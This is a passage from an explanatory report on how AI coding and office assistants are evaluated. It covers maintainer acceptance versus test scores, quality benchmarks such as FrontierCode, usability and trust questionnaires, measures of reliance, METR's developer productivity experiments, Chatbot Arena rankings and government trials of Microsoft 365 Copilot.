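The gap ranged from 18.3 points for scikit-learn to 43.1 for pytest. The pytest figure comes from one maintainer, who may simply have been strict. Four reviewers are also too few to represent maintainers in general.

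METR has only weak evidence that the gap between test scores and acceptance is growing. Acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores (standard error 5.5). Without GPT-5, which was not the leading model on this benchmark when it came out, the difference was 4.1 points (standard error 12.1), which is no evidence of a trend. For scikit-learn alone, the gap narrowed.

All five models are now old. Joel Becker, who co-wrote the study, said that even a two- to tenfold difference in performance closes quickly when AI capabilities double every three to six months, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. Newer models probably get more of their changes accepted, but high scores still don't guarantee acceptable work. Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real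 work?* None met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities.

### What a merge shows in ordinary work

Records of real pull requests avoid the artificial setting and are available for recent models. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) examines an unplanned interruption in June 2026, when a US export control directive made Anthropic's Fable 5 unavailable for 19 days. Most of its users switched to Opus 4.8, which scores 10.8 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro. Hua followed 297 of them before, during and after the interruption, and compared them with 8,908 developers who hadn't used Fable 5.

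The share of pull requests merged within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher when Fable 5 was available (95% confidence interval −1.4 to +4.3). The better benchmark score therefore came with little or no increase in merges.

This is weaker evidence about quality than it seems. About 93% of these developers' pull requests were merged within a week before Fable 5 came out, so a better model had little room to raise the figure. Hua also found that, in a sample of 2,019 pull requests, 95% were merged by the developer who opened them and 90% had no approval from anyone else. Most of these merges show that a developer was satisfied with code from their own assistant. METR's maintainers were judging a stranger's code for a project that many people rely on, which helps to explain why they rejected so much more.

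Merges also don't show how long the work took or how hard it was. A developer might have spent an extra hour correcting code from Opus 4.8 before merging it.

### Benchmarks that grade code quality

By the end of 2026, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro had lost much of their credibility as measures of the best models' ability. Ganhotra notes that developers have continued to publish scores on them, sometimes with a footnote about memorisation. The scores can still help to compare models, as METR said of SWE-bench Verified, but faulty tests and memorised answers make small differences between leading models hard to trust.

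Several newer benchmarks try to grade quality. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* (2026) counts what it calls "tasteful solves", combining tests of whether the code works with measures of how well it follows the project's habits. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark from the AI company Cognition that goes further, describing it as a test of whether a maintainer would merge the change. More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. They also wrote the grading criteria and decided which were blockers, meaning that failing one is serious enough to stop a merge. A change that fails any blocker scores zero, and any other change gets a weighted total of the criteria it meets.

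FrontierCode addresses both kinds of mistake. To avoid false failures, a language model adapts the tests to the names and wording in each solution, so a solution would no longer fail for lacking `get_annotation`. To avoid false passes, the grading program checks whether a change touches files it should have left alone. It also runs the tests written by the model being evaluated on the old code. These should fail, because a test that passes on the faulty code hasn't detected the fault. Another language model judges readability and style, and it has the same weaknesses as other language-model judges.

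One task was to add a new function to handle every warning a program prints. When a warning ran over several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the new function and printed the others directly. The output was identical, so the change would have passed an ordinary test. But if somebody later changed where the function sends its warnings, only the first line would go to the new place. The maintainer had made this flaw grounds for rejection, so the change failed.

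The newest version, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), has larger tasks and stricter criteria. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%. These scores are weighted totals, so they don't mean that maintainers would merge 45.5% of Opus 5.5's changes.

Lu and colleagues calculate that FrontierCode makes 81% fewer grading mistakes than other leading benchmarks. Outsiders would find this figure difficult to check because Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, keeps the tasks private to stop models from learning the answers. The criteria are also uncertain, because another maintainer of the same project might have chosen different blockers. METR's maintainers, after all, refused about a third of the human-written changes that their own projects had merged. Cognition could test its criteria by asking maintainers who hadn't written them to review a sample of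 passing and failing changes without knowing the scores.

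## What do people's ratings of software tell us?

METR's maintainers read each change before they accepted or refused it. Chatbot users usually form a looser judgement over hours or weeks, and researchers often record it with a questionnaire. To interpret the resulting score, a reader needs to know which statements people responded to and where the comparison figure came from, even though the score looks as easy to compare as a benchmark score.

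### How answers become a score

The professionals who tried KICoPro, the chat assistant that draws process diagrams, filled in the Chatbot Usability Questionnaire (CUQ). It has 16 statements, each rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The odd-numbered statements are favourable, such as "The chatbot understood me well", and the even-numbered ones are critical, such as "The chatbot seemed too robotic". Someone who ticks 5 for every statement without reading them therefore gives the chatbot 50 out of 100.

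According to the guide to Ulster University's *Chatbot Usability Questionnaire*, the researcher adds up the answers to the eight favourable statements and subtracts 8, so that the lowest possible total is zero. The researcher then adds up the answers to the eight criticisms and subtracts that sum from 40, so that disagreeing with a criticism earns points. Adding the two results gives a score out of 64, which the researcher converts to a score out of 100.

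Lauer and colleagues published the average answer to every statement, so anyone can repeat the calculation for KICoPro. The favourable averages add up to 28 and the critical ones to 17:

((28 − 8) + (40 − 17)) / 64 = 43/64, or 67.2 out of 100.

Each statement is worth four of the 64 points, regardless of how much it matters to the user. KICoPro earned 3.8 of the four points for not seeming unfriendly, but only 2.2 for understanding people well. None of the statements concerns whether a diagram is correct. The closest is "Chatbot responses were useful, appropriate and informative", which a user could agree with after receiving a helpful diagram that contains a mistake.

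The critical statements are easy to misread. The average answer to "The chatbot seemed unable to handle any errors" was 1.8, which means that people mostly disagreed with the criticism, and KICoPro earned 3.2 of the four points. Lauer and colleagues nevertheless mark this item as a serious weakness.

To measure trust, participants responded to eight statements adapted from the Trust Scale for the AI Context (TAI), including whether the tool was predictable, whether its results were correct and whether it did better than an inexperienced person. After Lauer and colleagues reversed the scoring of the one unfavourable statement, the average responses to the eight statements added up to 23.6. Possible totals range from 8 to 40, so the score is (23.6 − 8)/32, or 48.8%.

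The participants' average answer was 2.95, just below the neutral answer of 3, which corresponds to 50% on this scale. The percentage doesn't mean that half of them trusted KICoPro, or that they trusted it about half the time.

### Why the two scores are hard to compare

Lauer and colleagues call the difference of about 18 points between the two results a "usability trust gap". They take it to mean that people can find the software pleasant to use without being confident in its output. This interpretation is plausible, and the low rating for correct results supports it. The size of the gap means much less, because the two questionnaires cover different things and their thresholds come from different sources.

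| | Usability | Trust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Statements | 16, half of them critical | 8, one of them critical |
| Main subjects | Friendliness, ease of use, understanding, handling of errors | Predictability, correctness, safety of relying on the tool |
| KICoPro's score | 67.2 | 48.8 |
| Average answer, with criticisms reversed | 3.69 out of 5 | 2.95 out of 5 |
| Threshold in the study | 68 | 60 |
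| Origin of the threshold | Probably the average for another questionnaire | None given |

The gap between the usability and trust ratings depends partly on which statements people were asked to rate. On the trust questionnaire, they gave 3.8 to the statement that KICoPro would outperform a novice, the same as they gave to "useful, appropriate and informative" on the usability questionnaire. If the trust questionnaire had included more statements like the one about a novice, the gap would have been smaller even with the same opinions.

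Lauer and colleagues attribute the threshold of 68 to validation research on the CUQ. However, Ulster University gives 68 as the benchmark for the System Usability Scale (SUS), a ten-statement questionnaire from 1986, and says CUQ scores run from 0 to 100 so that people can compare them with SUS scores. According to UXPA's *SUStisfied?*, 68 was the average SUS score in almost 500 studies with more than 5,000 users, who rated business software, websites and mobile phones, among other things. KICoPro therefore probably fell just short of an average for conventional software rather than for chatbots.

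The average score of 68 has also come to be treated as a minimum standard. *Assessing the Feasibility, Usability, Acceptability, and Efficacy of an AI Chatbot*, a study of a sleep chatbot, describes 68 as the usual CUQ threshold for acceptable usability. On one common interpretation of SUS scores, however, "acceptable" begins above 71.

Scores on the two questionnaires aren't interchangeable either. In the 2019 paper *Usability testing of a healthcare chatbot*, Holmes, Moorhead and colleagues had 30 people rate a weight-loss chatbot on both. It averaged 84.8 on SUS and 76.2 on the CUQ. If KICoPro's CUQ score were also 8.6 points lower than its SUS score, the professionals would have given it about 76 on SUS, well above the average. One chatbot is far too little evidence for a conversion rule, but it shows that we can't conclude anything from a shortfall of 0.8 points.

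The average SUS score for today's chatbots might be higher than 68. In MeasuringU's *The User Experience of AI-Based Chat Software (2025)*, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all scored in the mid-70s or above, with no statistically significant differences between them. A company that wants to know whether its assistant is unusually hard to use would learn more by giving the same questionnaire to people who have used a competing assistant for the same work.

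### What validation has shown

Researchers validate a questionnaire by checking whether its scores behave as they should if it measures the right thing. In *Towards validating a chatbot usability scale* (2023), 26 people used three chatbots chosen as examples of good, average and poor usability. The three chatbots' CUQ scores differed significantly. When the participants repeated the exercise two weeks later, their new answers correlated well with their old ones (above 0.7).

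Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures*, ran a much larger test of the TAI. They showed 1,485 US adults two videos each, one of a chatbot and one of a self-driving car, with the system working properly in one video and failing badly in the other. The failing chatbot said that the sky is brown and that 50 is bigger than 5,000. The failing car didn't appear to slow down for a pedestrian at a crossing.

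The average TAI answers were 3.55 for the good chatbot (about 64% on the percentage scale that Lauer and colleagues used), 1.73 for the bad one (about 18%) and 3.14 for the good car (about 54%). The good car drove through a city without a single fault, but it would have missed the 60% threshold that Lauer and colleagues applied to KICoPro. People have good reasons to hold back their trust after one short video, and a fixed threshold doesn't account for those reasons.

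Both questionnaires passed easy tests. Almost any sensible set of statements would separate a chatbot that answers correctly when asked the colour of the sky from one that doesn't. A buyer is more likely to be choosing between an assistant that is right 90% of the time and one that is right 95% of the time, and neither study shows that people would rate the two differently.

Scharowski and colleagues also examined whether one attitude lies behind all the answers. If it does, people who agree strongly with one favourable statement should tend to agree with the others and disagree with the criticisms. This was true of the TAI but not of an older and more popular questionnaire, the Trust between People and Automation scale. Answers to the older scale were better explained by two attitudes, trust and distrust, so they advise researchers who use it to report two scores.

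The distinction is useful because a person can hold both attitudes at once. Scharowski and colleagues give the example of someone who happily lets a chatbot write poems but always checks the references it supplies. A single score would put her in the middle, next to a person who has never used the chatbot and has no opinion. Similarly, the KICoPro participants weren't suspicious of the tool but didn't expect correct results from it, and the overall figure of 48.8% doesn't show either. Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge that the split may partly come from the wording, since people can misread negative statements.

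They also warn that changing the statements can change what a questionnaire measures, so researchers should check it again after adapting it. Lauer and colleagues adapted the TAI, but five people are too few to check the adapted version. They wrote the third questionnaire, on diagram quality, themselves, and it had not been validated before.

### When low trust is the right answer

The most common definition of trust in this research comes from *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), which describes trust as a person's attitude that a system will help her reach her goals when she is uncertain and has something to lose. Reliance is a behaviour, so it can differ from trust. An office worker may have little trust in an assistant's answer but use it because her manager wants a reply by noon, while her colleague may trust the assistant completely but never open it.

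Lee and See argue that trust guides reliance mainly when a system is too complicated for people to understand fully. Language models fit that description, so trust can have a large effect on how people use them. The effect is good only if trust is calibrated, meaning that it matches how reliable the software is. People who trust the software too much accept its mistakes, while those who trust it too little do work by hand that it would have done well.

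A higher trust score is therefore not always an improvement. KICoPro left out parts of long processes and made changes nobody had asked for, so a professional who expected mistakes from it was probably right. Suppose the developers redesign the tool and its trust score rises from 49% to 65%. Users may have noticed a real improvement, such as diagrams with half as many errors. But if the developers only made the diagrams look neater, users will check them less carefully and more errors will reach the people who work from the diagrams.

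To tell these cases apart, the developers need to know how often the diagrams are right, preferably for each type of task. Lauer and colleagues didn't measure this, so their study can't show whether the participants' trust was too low, too high or about right. Any fixed target for trust has the same problem, because users should trust a tool much less if it makes an error in every second diagram than if it makes one in every hundredth.

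### Recording which advice people accept

Researchers can study reliance directly by watching what people do with advice. In the usual experiment, a participant answers a question alone, sees the software's answer and then gives a final answer. A simple measure is the switch fraction, the share of cases in which people drop their own answer and adopt the software's. For numerical estimates, researchers can also calculate the weight of advice, which is (final answer − first answer)/(advice − first answer). If someone first guesses 100, sees advice of 200 and settles on 150, the weight is 0.5.

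*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that these measures describe how much people rely on the software, and that it is harder to measure whether they should. To measure that, the researcher must know which advice was right. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out the four possible outcomes when the person and the software disagree and one of them is right.

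| | The person switches to the advice | The person keeps her own answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advice right, first answer wrong | Correct reliance on the software | Under-reliance |
| Advice wrong, first answer right | Over-reliance | Correct reliance on herself |

Two percentages summarise the table: the share of right advice that people accept (top row) and the share of wrong advice that they reject (bottom row). *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) uses similar measures for advice from language models.

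For example, suppose two groups each receive right advice in 60 cases and wrong advice in 40. The first group accepts the right advice 45 times and the wrong advice 20 times. The second accepts the right advice 55 times and the wrong advice 10 times. Both groups have a switch fraction of 65%. But the first group accepts 75% of the right advice and rejects 50% of the wrong advice, compared with 92% and 75% in the second. The first group finishes with 65 correct answers and the second with 85.

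The ChatBench figures show how often people corrected wrong answers, and how often they changed right answers to wrong ones, after consulting the chatbot. These figures come close to measuring appropriate reliance, but they don't separate cases in which the chatbot gave good advice from cases in which it gave bad advice or none.

The method suits multiple-choice questions better than most work people do with language models. A process diagram can be right about nine steps and wrong about the tenth, so accepting it can't be classed as simply correct or simply over-reliant. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* deals with a mild version of this problem in its numerical task, where switching to an estimate that is wrong but closer to the truth counts as good reliance. Its other task, based on law-school admission questions, treats all wrong options as equally wrong.

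Users of a real product seldom write down their own answer first, and having to do so may make them more critical of the advice. Errors are also rare in good software. If an assistant is wrong once in 50 replies, a session of 20 questions will usually contain no wrong advice to reject. Researchers can plant errors, but participants who notice them may then trust the software less than it deserves.

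### Developers who thought they were faster

People can also misjudge how much a tool helps them. The clearest evidence comes from a METR experiment, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 developers who had contributed to large open-source projects for an average of five years, and paid them $150 an hour.

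The developers listed 246 real tasks they wanted to do on these projects, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. Each task was then randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, they mainly used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, though they were free to use other tools or none.

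The developers defined the tasks before a random draw decided which ones allowed AI, so splitting one job into three or writing longer code with AI could not make them look more productive. Becker and colleagues found that tasks took 19% longer on average when the developers could use AI than when they could not, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%.

The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%. After working both with and without it, they estimated that it had cut their time by 20%, when it had actually slowed them down. For a task that took an hour without AI, they believed they had needed about 48 minutes with it, but the true figure was about 71. Outside experts, who hadn't done the work, predicted even larger savings, 39% among economists and 38% among machine-learning researchers.

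The developers themselves supplied both the measured times and the mistaken belief. They reported how long they had spent on each task soon after finishing it, and Becker and colleagues had screen recordings to check that the developers followed the rules. To form the belief, the developers had to estimate how long the same tasks would have taken without AI, which is harder. People can often report what they did fairly accurately and still be poor at estimating what would otherwise have happened. The time savings that GitHub Copilot users reported in Reiter's example depend on this kind of estimate.

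Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five, evidence against six and no clear answer for the other ten. Some of the likely causes were specific to this setting, where the developers worked on projects that they knew extremely well and that had high standards. The researchers said the result did not show that AI is useless elsewhere or that later models would fail to help in the same setting.

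### Why the experiment could not be repeated

METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The developers submitted more than 800 tasks, and METR again randomly chose which ones they could do with AI. METR (2026) reported the results in February.

| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early 2025, 16 developers | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
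| Late 2025, 10 returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both new intervals include zero, so neither result alone rules out that AI made no difference. METR thought the true savings were probably larger, because the people and tasks that gained most from AI were missing from the data. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One said he avoided submitting tasks that would take him 20 hours but that AI could finish in two.

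For example, suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand, and AI would save 10% of the time on five of them and 80% on the other five. If she submits only the first five, the experiment will measure a saving of 10%, which is correct for those tasks, but the saving across all ten is 45%.

Other problems added to the uncertainty. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave developers less reason to accept working without AI. Some developers ran several AI agents at once, or did other work while an agent was busy, and found it hard to say how long a task had taken. One developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

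The 19% slowdown comes from an experiment with models from early 2025 and no longer describes current AI tools. By early 2026, METR believed that developers were gaining more from AI than a year before. In METR's November 2026 pilot, people worked much faster with a newer model than with an older one, which was itself much newer than the models in the slowdown experiment.

Even if AI no longer slows people down, their beliefs about its effect on their speed may still differ from the measured effect, but nobody knows by how much. METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When asked about the value of their work, respondents gave lower estimates, with medians ranging from 1.4 to 2 times as much. AI can raise speed more than value when it helps people quickly build things that aren't worth much,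 such as a chart of little use.

METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier experiment, gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR also looked closely at seven people who had reported at least tenfold gains on two or more of the questions about value. It could see published work from two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated. However, the respondents weren't a random sample of technical workers, and only about 2% of those METR emailed replied. The early-2025 experiment is the only study METR knows of that compared beliefs with measurements for the same people, so there is no sound basis for subtracting a fixed amount from what people report today.

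### Satisfaction with products people chose

Surveys of the general public can rank the same products differently. The American Customer Satisfaction Index (ACSI) gave AI platforms an average of 73 out of 100 in a survey of 2,711 US adults (ACSI, *As AI Use Grows, Americans Worry About Losing Human Interaction*, 2026). Google's Gemini came first with 76, and Claude and ChatGPT both had 73 (ACSI, *AI Platforms*, 2026). In a YouGov survey that ran from March to July 2026, Claude led Gemini by 56.2 to 46.5 (TechRadar, *Claude wins out in major user satisfaction survey, beating Gemini and ChatGPT*).

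YouGov used a net score and included former users, so the numbers aren't on the same scale. A more basic problem is that people rate products they have chosen. Programmers rate a product that appeals to programmers, while whoever owns a phone rates the product that comes with it. Ratings of individual qualities may also not be independent. ACSI's respondents gave accuracy, trustworthiness and the look and feel of the interface 74 each. Some may have been expressing one general impression three times, particularly as few users can check an assistant's accuracy.

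### What a preference vote records

Chatbot Arena avoids some of these problems by having the same person compare two answers without knowing which models wrote them. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, launched the website in 2023, and a company called LMArena later took it over. A visitor types any request, receives answers from two models, and votes for one or says that they are equally good or both bad. The site then shows which models they were.

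The site turns millions of votes into a rating for each model. It assumes that the chance of model A beating model B depends only on the difference between their ratings, R:

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

A model rated 100 points above another should win 64% of the votes between them that aren't ties. With a 20-point lead it should win 53%, so the top model on the leaderboard may lose almost half of its contests with the runner-up.

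A vote records which of two answers one visitor preferred, usually soon after reading them. Voters write their own requests, so the test is harder to memorise than a fixed set of questions, and voters have some idea of what a good answer would contain. But most voters don't run the code or look up the facts. A vote is also weak evidence about a company's finished product, because the site supplies its own interface and the model has no access to the company's documents.

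The result depends on who votes and what they are asked to judge. Tom's Guide's *27 AI models were ranked by the public and ChatGPT came 8th* describes another public ranking, from when GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 were current. Those models usually did well on other tests, but GPT-4.1 came eighth and the two Claude models came eleventh and twelfth. Le Chat, the assistant from the French company Mistral, tended to do better on experience and trust than on benchmarks.

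Style affects votes as well. In 2024, Chatbot Arena's operators added the length of each answer and its use of headings, bold type and lists to their statistical model. They could then estimate how the models would rank if their answers looked alike. Length had the largest effect. Some small models that wrote long, heavily formatted answers fell in the ranking, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. The correction can go too far, however, because a longer answer may cover something the other one left out.

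Developers can also influence the ranking through what they submit. Singh, Nan and colleagues argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that a few large companies could test many unreleased versions of a model privately and publish only the best. They counted 27 private versions from Meta before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models competed on the same leaderboard.

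Choosing the highest-rated of many versions raises the score in two ways. First, the highest rating is partly luck. If ten versions are equally good and each rating has a random error of about 10 points, the highest will be about 15 points too high on average. Second, the developer learns which version voters like most. That version really is better at winning votes, though it may not be better at anything else.

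LMArena replied that it published scores only for models that developers had released, that any developer could submit versions for testing, and that the paper contained a faulty simulation and incorrect figures. LMArena saw no unfairness in one company choosing to run more tests than another. Its reply is strongest for ratings that were too high by luck, because new votes after the release gradually correct them, but those votes don't correct for a developer picking the version that pleases voters, since the new voters have the same tastes.

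Llama 4 showed how large that second effect can be. In April 2025, Meta advertised a second-place rating for its Maverick model, but the rating belonged to an experimental version adjusted for conversation. LMArena said that Meta should have made this clearer, and it published a sample of the votes and changed its rules. When LMArena tested the version that people could download, it ranked around thirtieth.

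## What becomes visible only when an organisation uses the software?

Organisational fit is how well software suits the workplace where it is used. An employee who accepts an answer from the software may have to put it into her company's format, explain it to her manager and correct it when a customer complains, whereas a visitor to Chatbot Arena only compares two answers and leaves. The five professionals who tried the KICoPro prototype noticed one aspect of organisational fit when its diagrams broke their employer's labelling rules, but such a small test could not show whether a whole department would adopt the software.

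Organisational fit is too broad to measure as a single quality. An evaluator can divide it into six parts and look for evidence on each.

| Part | Evidence of a good fit | Evidence of a bad fit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uptake | People keep using the tool for suitable tasks once the novelty has gone | Use declines, or people with suitable work never open it |
| Time spent checking | Producing and checking a document takes less time than writing it by hand, with no more errors | Checking uses up the time saved, or people stop checking |
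| Local conventions | Colleagues accept the output with few changes | Staff make the same corrections every time |
| Access to data | Answers draw on current files that the user is allowed to see | The tool can't reach the files people need, or shows them files they shouldn't see |
| Responsibility for errors | Staff know who checks the output, who answers for mistakes and when to disclose AI use | Everyone assumes that somebody else has checked, or people hide their use |
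| Effects on colleagues | People without the tool receive better work, or receive it sooner | They have more to read, correct or query |

Evaluators need to interpret these signs together. Low uptake may mean that the tool is poor, that nobody has shown staff how to use it, or that they have little work it could help with. High uptake may only mean that a manager told staff to use it.

### Two government trials

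Two government departments have published detailed evaluations of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that works inside Word, Outlook, Teams and other office programs. It is a different product from GitHub Copilot, the coding assistant. The Australian Treasury's *Evaluation of a trial of generative artificial intelligence (Copilot)* (2025) covers 218 staff who volunteered for a 14-week trial in 2024. The evaluators surveyed participants before, during and after the trial, surveyed their managers, held focus groups and kept a log of reported problems.

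The UK trial was larger and used more methods. The Department for Business and Trade gave out 1,000 M365 Copilot licences from October to December 2024, about 70% to volunteers and 30% to randomly chosen staff (*The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot*, 2025). It obtained usage logs from Microsoft, asked licence holders to keep a one-week diary of every task they used Copilot for, and interviewed 13 of them. It also held a focus group with colleagues who had no licence and watched 11 people do set tasks, six with Copilot and five without.

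### Who used it, and who replied

According to the logs, an average of 64% of the UK licence holders used Copilot at least once in a given week, and about 30% on a given working day. These figures are not adjusted for leave or sickness. Interviewees tended to say they had used Copilot more as the pilot went on, yet the weekly share of active users peaked at 68% in mid-October, near the start. Both could be true if keen users gave it more work while others stopped using it, but the department couldn't check this because it had no logs for individuals.

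The Treasury had to ask people how often they used Copilot. In the survey after the trial, 61% said they used it at least twice a week and 2% said they had never used it. But in the short surveys during the trial, the share who said they used it less than once a week or not at all rose from 24% to 40%. Different people answered each time, so the trend is uncertain. The evaluators suspected that people who disliked Copilot had stopped replying, which would make all the survey results too favourable.

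The UK diaries have a similar weakness. Of the 300 people whose diaries the department analysed, 72% were satisfied with Copilot and fewer than 1% were dissatisfied. That comes to 215 satisfied people out of about 1,000 licence holders, and most of the others returned no diary. About 35% of volunteers returned a diary, compared with about 18% of the staff who had received a licence at random.

The Department for Business and Trade found no significant difference in satisfaction between the two groups and treated the diaries as representative, while warning of biases it could not detect. However, the comparison includes only people who replied. Four-fifths of the randomly chosen staff did not, so their views are missing, even though randomly chosen staff are the best guide to how ordinary employees would react.

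Expectations also affected uptake in Australia. Before the trial, none of the 100 people who completed both main surveys felt negative about using Copilot at the Treasury. Afterwards, 21% did, and 59% said it had helped with no more than a quarter of their weekly work. Some had given up after a few poor results. Publicity for the trial had mentioned that Copilot used the same technology as ChatGPT, which may have attracted people who expected too much.

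### Where diaries and observed tasks disagreed

For each task in the UK diaries, people recorded how long it had taken with Copilot and estimated how long it would have taken without it. The difference was the time saved. But if someone hadn't used Copilot's output, or had done the task only because Copilot made it possible, the evaluators counted all the time spent as a loss.

Suppose an official spends 20 minutes making a newsletter picture with Copilot and thinks it would have taken an hour by hand. The simple calculation gives a saving of 40 minutes, but if she would never have made a picture without Copilot, the corrected figure is a loss of 20 minutes. Corrections like these reduced the average saving for data analysis from 2 hours to 0.6 hours, and turned a saving of 1.5 hours on images into a loss of half an hour. Counting all the time spent on extra tasks as a loss may be too severe,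 since some of them are worth doing.

The observed sessions tested whether people's estimates were believable. Participants worked on fictional tasks, and an analyst scored the results from 1 to 5 without knowing who had used Copilot.

| Task | Time saved, from diaries | Observed time with Copilot | Observed time without | Accuracy with Copilot | Accuracy without |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
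| Summarising reports | 0.8 hours | 12 min 37 s | 41 min 34 s | 4 | 2.5 |
| Writing an email | 0.2 hours | 7 min 30 s | 7 min 43 s | 4.3 | 4 |
| Analysing data in Excel | 0.6 hours | 25 min 1 s | 20 min 33 s | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| Making slides | None | 10 min 47 s | 18 min 30 s | 1.5 | 5 |

In both the diaries and the observed tasks, Copilot helped with summaries and made little difference to the time an email took. For data analysis, diary writers reported saving time, but the observed users were slower and less accurate. The results also differed for slides, which the observed users finished much sooner but did badly. Measured by time alone, the slides would have counted as a success.

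The observed sessions and the diaries conflict on two of the four tasks. The department was therefore too generous in concluding that the two showed similar trends and that reporting bias had only a small effect as a result. Satisfaction didn't reveal the problem with data analysis either, since diary writers were satisfied with at least 74% of those uses.

The observed sessions can't settle the matter either, because no more than three people did each task in each group, so one unusually good or bad Excel user could account for the difference. The two methods also covered different work. People choose when to use Copilot in their own jobs and may give it only the analysis it handles well, whereas the observed participants had to use it on tasks the researchers had prepared. A larger study could give the same tasks to 50 people in each group, then have a specialist check a sample of the analyses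 recorded in the diaries.

### Checking and responsibility

Some Treasury staff found that correcting their requests to Copilot and checking its replies took longer than doing the work themselves. In the UK, the effect depended on the task. Diary writers spent less time checking in 51% of the cases where they used Copilot for an email, but more time in 30% of the cases where they used it for slides.

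Less checking is a benefit only if the output contains no more mistakes than before. When the department asked people whether they had seen false or misleading information presented as fact, 22% said yes and 43% said no. Those who said no may have received accurate answers, or may not have looked closely. Some interviewees admitted that they didn't review output thoroughly when they didn't plan to share it. To find out which explanation is right, an organisation needs somebody to check finished documents against their sources and count the errors that remain.

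Responsibility was unclear in both departments. Treasury staff wanted to be open about using Copilot but didn't know when to tell their managers, or how to credit it in a briefing. The evaluators recommended guidelines that would keep staff responsible for anything they produced with AI. In the UK, some users hadn't read the security guidance, while others were so unsure of the rules that they avoided Copilot for tasks where it was safe to use.

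The UK department also had a standard disclaimer for documents that AI had helped to write. Nobody mentioned it in the interviews, but some people in the observed sessions added it to their work without being asked. Interviews alone would have suggested that staff ignored it.

### The same product behind different walls

The Treasury's version of Copilot had limited or no internet access because the department must protect confidential information. Staff also had trouble using it with PDF files, with large numbers of documents and across several programs at once. One participant with a personal licence for the unrestricted version got better results with that version. A benchmark of the underlying model, or even of the standard product, would therefore have overestimated what Treasury staff could do with their version.

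Too much access is also a risk. An assistant that can search every file its user has permission to open may turn up a salary list that somebody shared by mistake years ago. The Treasury made participants audit their file permissions before they received a licence. A company could check for this problem in a technical test by planting a few restricted documents and seeing whether the assistant quotes them to the wrong person.

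UK users also made smaller but constant corrections, changing American spellings to British ones and adjusting the tone of emails to match their own. Copilot suited jobs with a heavy administrative load, such as human resources, better than jobs where exact wording matters. The report puts legal work in the second group, although the evaluators interviewed nobody in a legal role. One interviewee who handled legal text said "it's important that every word is right".

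An average can also hide people whom the software suits unusually well. Neurodivergent staff in the UK trial were more likely to recommend Copilot. The evaluators compared many groups, so one or two differences could be due to chance, but the interviews suggest how the benefit arises. A user with a hearing disability no longer had to concentrate on every word of a meeting, because Copilot kept a record. Treasury staff who worked part-time or had missed meetings through illness also benefited from meeting summaries.

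### Colleagues who did not have it

Zhao, Ziems and colleagues point out in *Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a Stanford University report for companies, that software affects people who never use it, such as a patient whose doctor consults a language model. At work, these people include anyone who reads, approves or acts on what a language model helped to write.

The UK department asked six such colleagues, five in a focus group and one by email. None had noticed licence holders getting more done. In Australia, 63% of participants said Copilot had improved how they worked. Of the managers who replied, 41% saw an improvement and the rest saw no effect. Managers may miss real improvements, such as finding a file sooner, because staff don't usually mention them. But if staff produce more or better work, as a department would hope, someone other than the user should eventually notice.

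UK staff used Copilot less when their colleagues or managers were wary of it. Two teams doing the same kind of work with the same software could therefore get different results because only one team's manager approved of it.

### Minutes saved and work done

Newer and larger evaluations mostly report time saved. The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) compares survey answers from 1,716 staff with licences and 2,535 without. After allowing for differences in age, grade, type of job and enthusiasm for AI, the department estimated that Copilot saved 19 minutes a day on routine tasks. It reports larger savings for two individual tasks (26 minutes for searching and 25 for emails), so the 19 minutes is apparently an average across tasks rather than a daily total.

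The comparison group is better than a survey of users alone, but it doesn't remove selection bias. Staff received licences by volunteering or being nominated by colleagues, and the keenest may already have worked differently. There was also no survey before the trial, and all the times were self-reported.

Other public bodies have reported bigger savings with less protection against bias. A trial with 20,000 British civil servants found a saving of 26 minutes a day, according to the Department for Work and Pensions, but had no formal comparison group. In June 2026, NHS England began giving Copilot to 505,000 staff after a trial of 30,000 people with a reported saving of 43 minutes a day (Constantin, 2026, *NHS England rolls out Microsoft 365 Copilot to 505,000 staff*). These figures may differ because of the jobs, the software or how each organisation asked about time saved.

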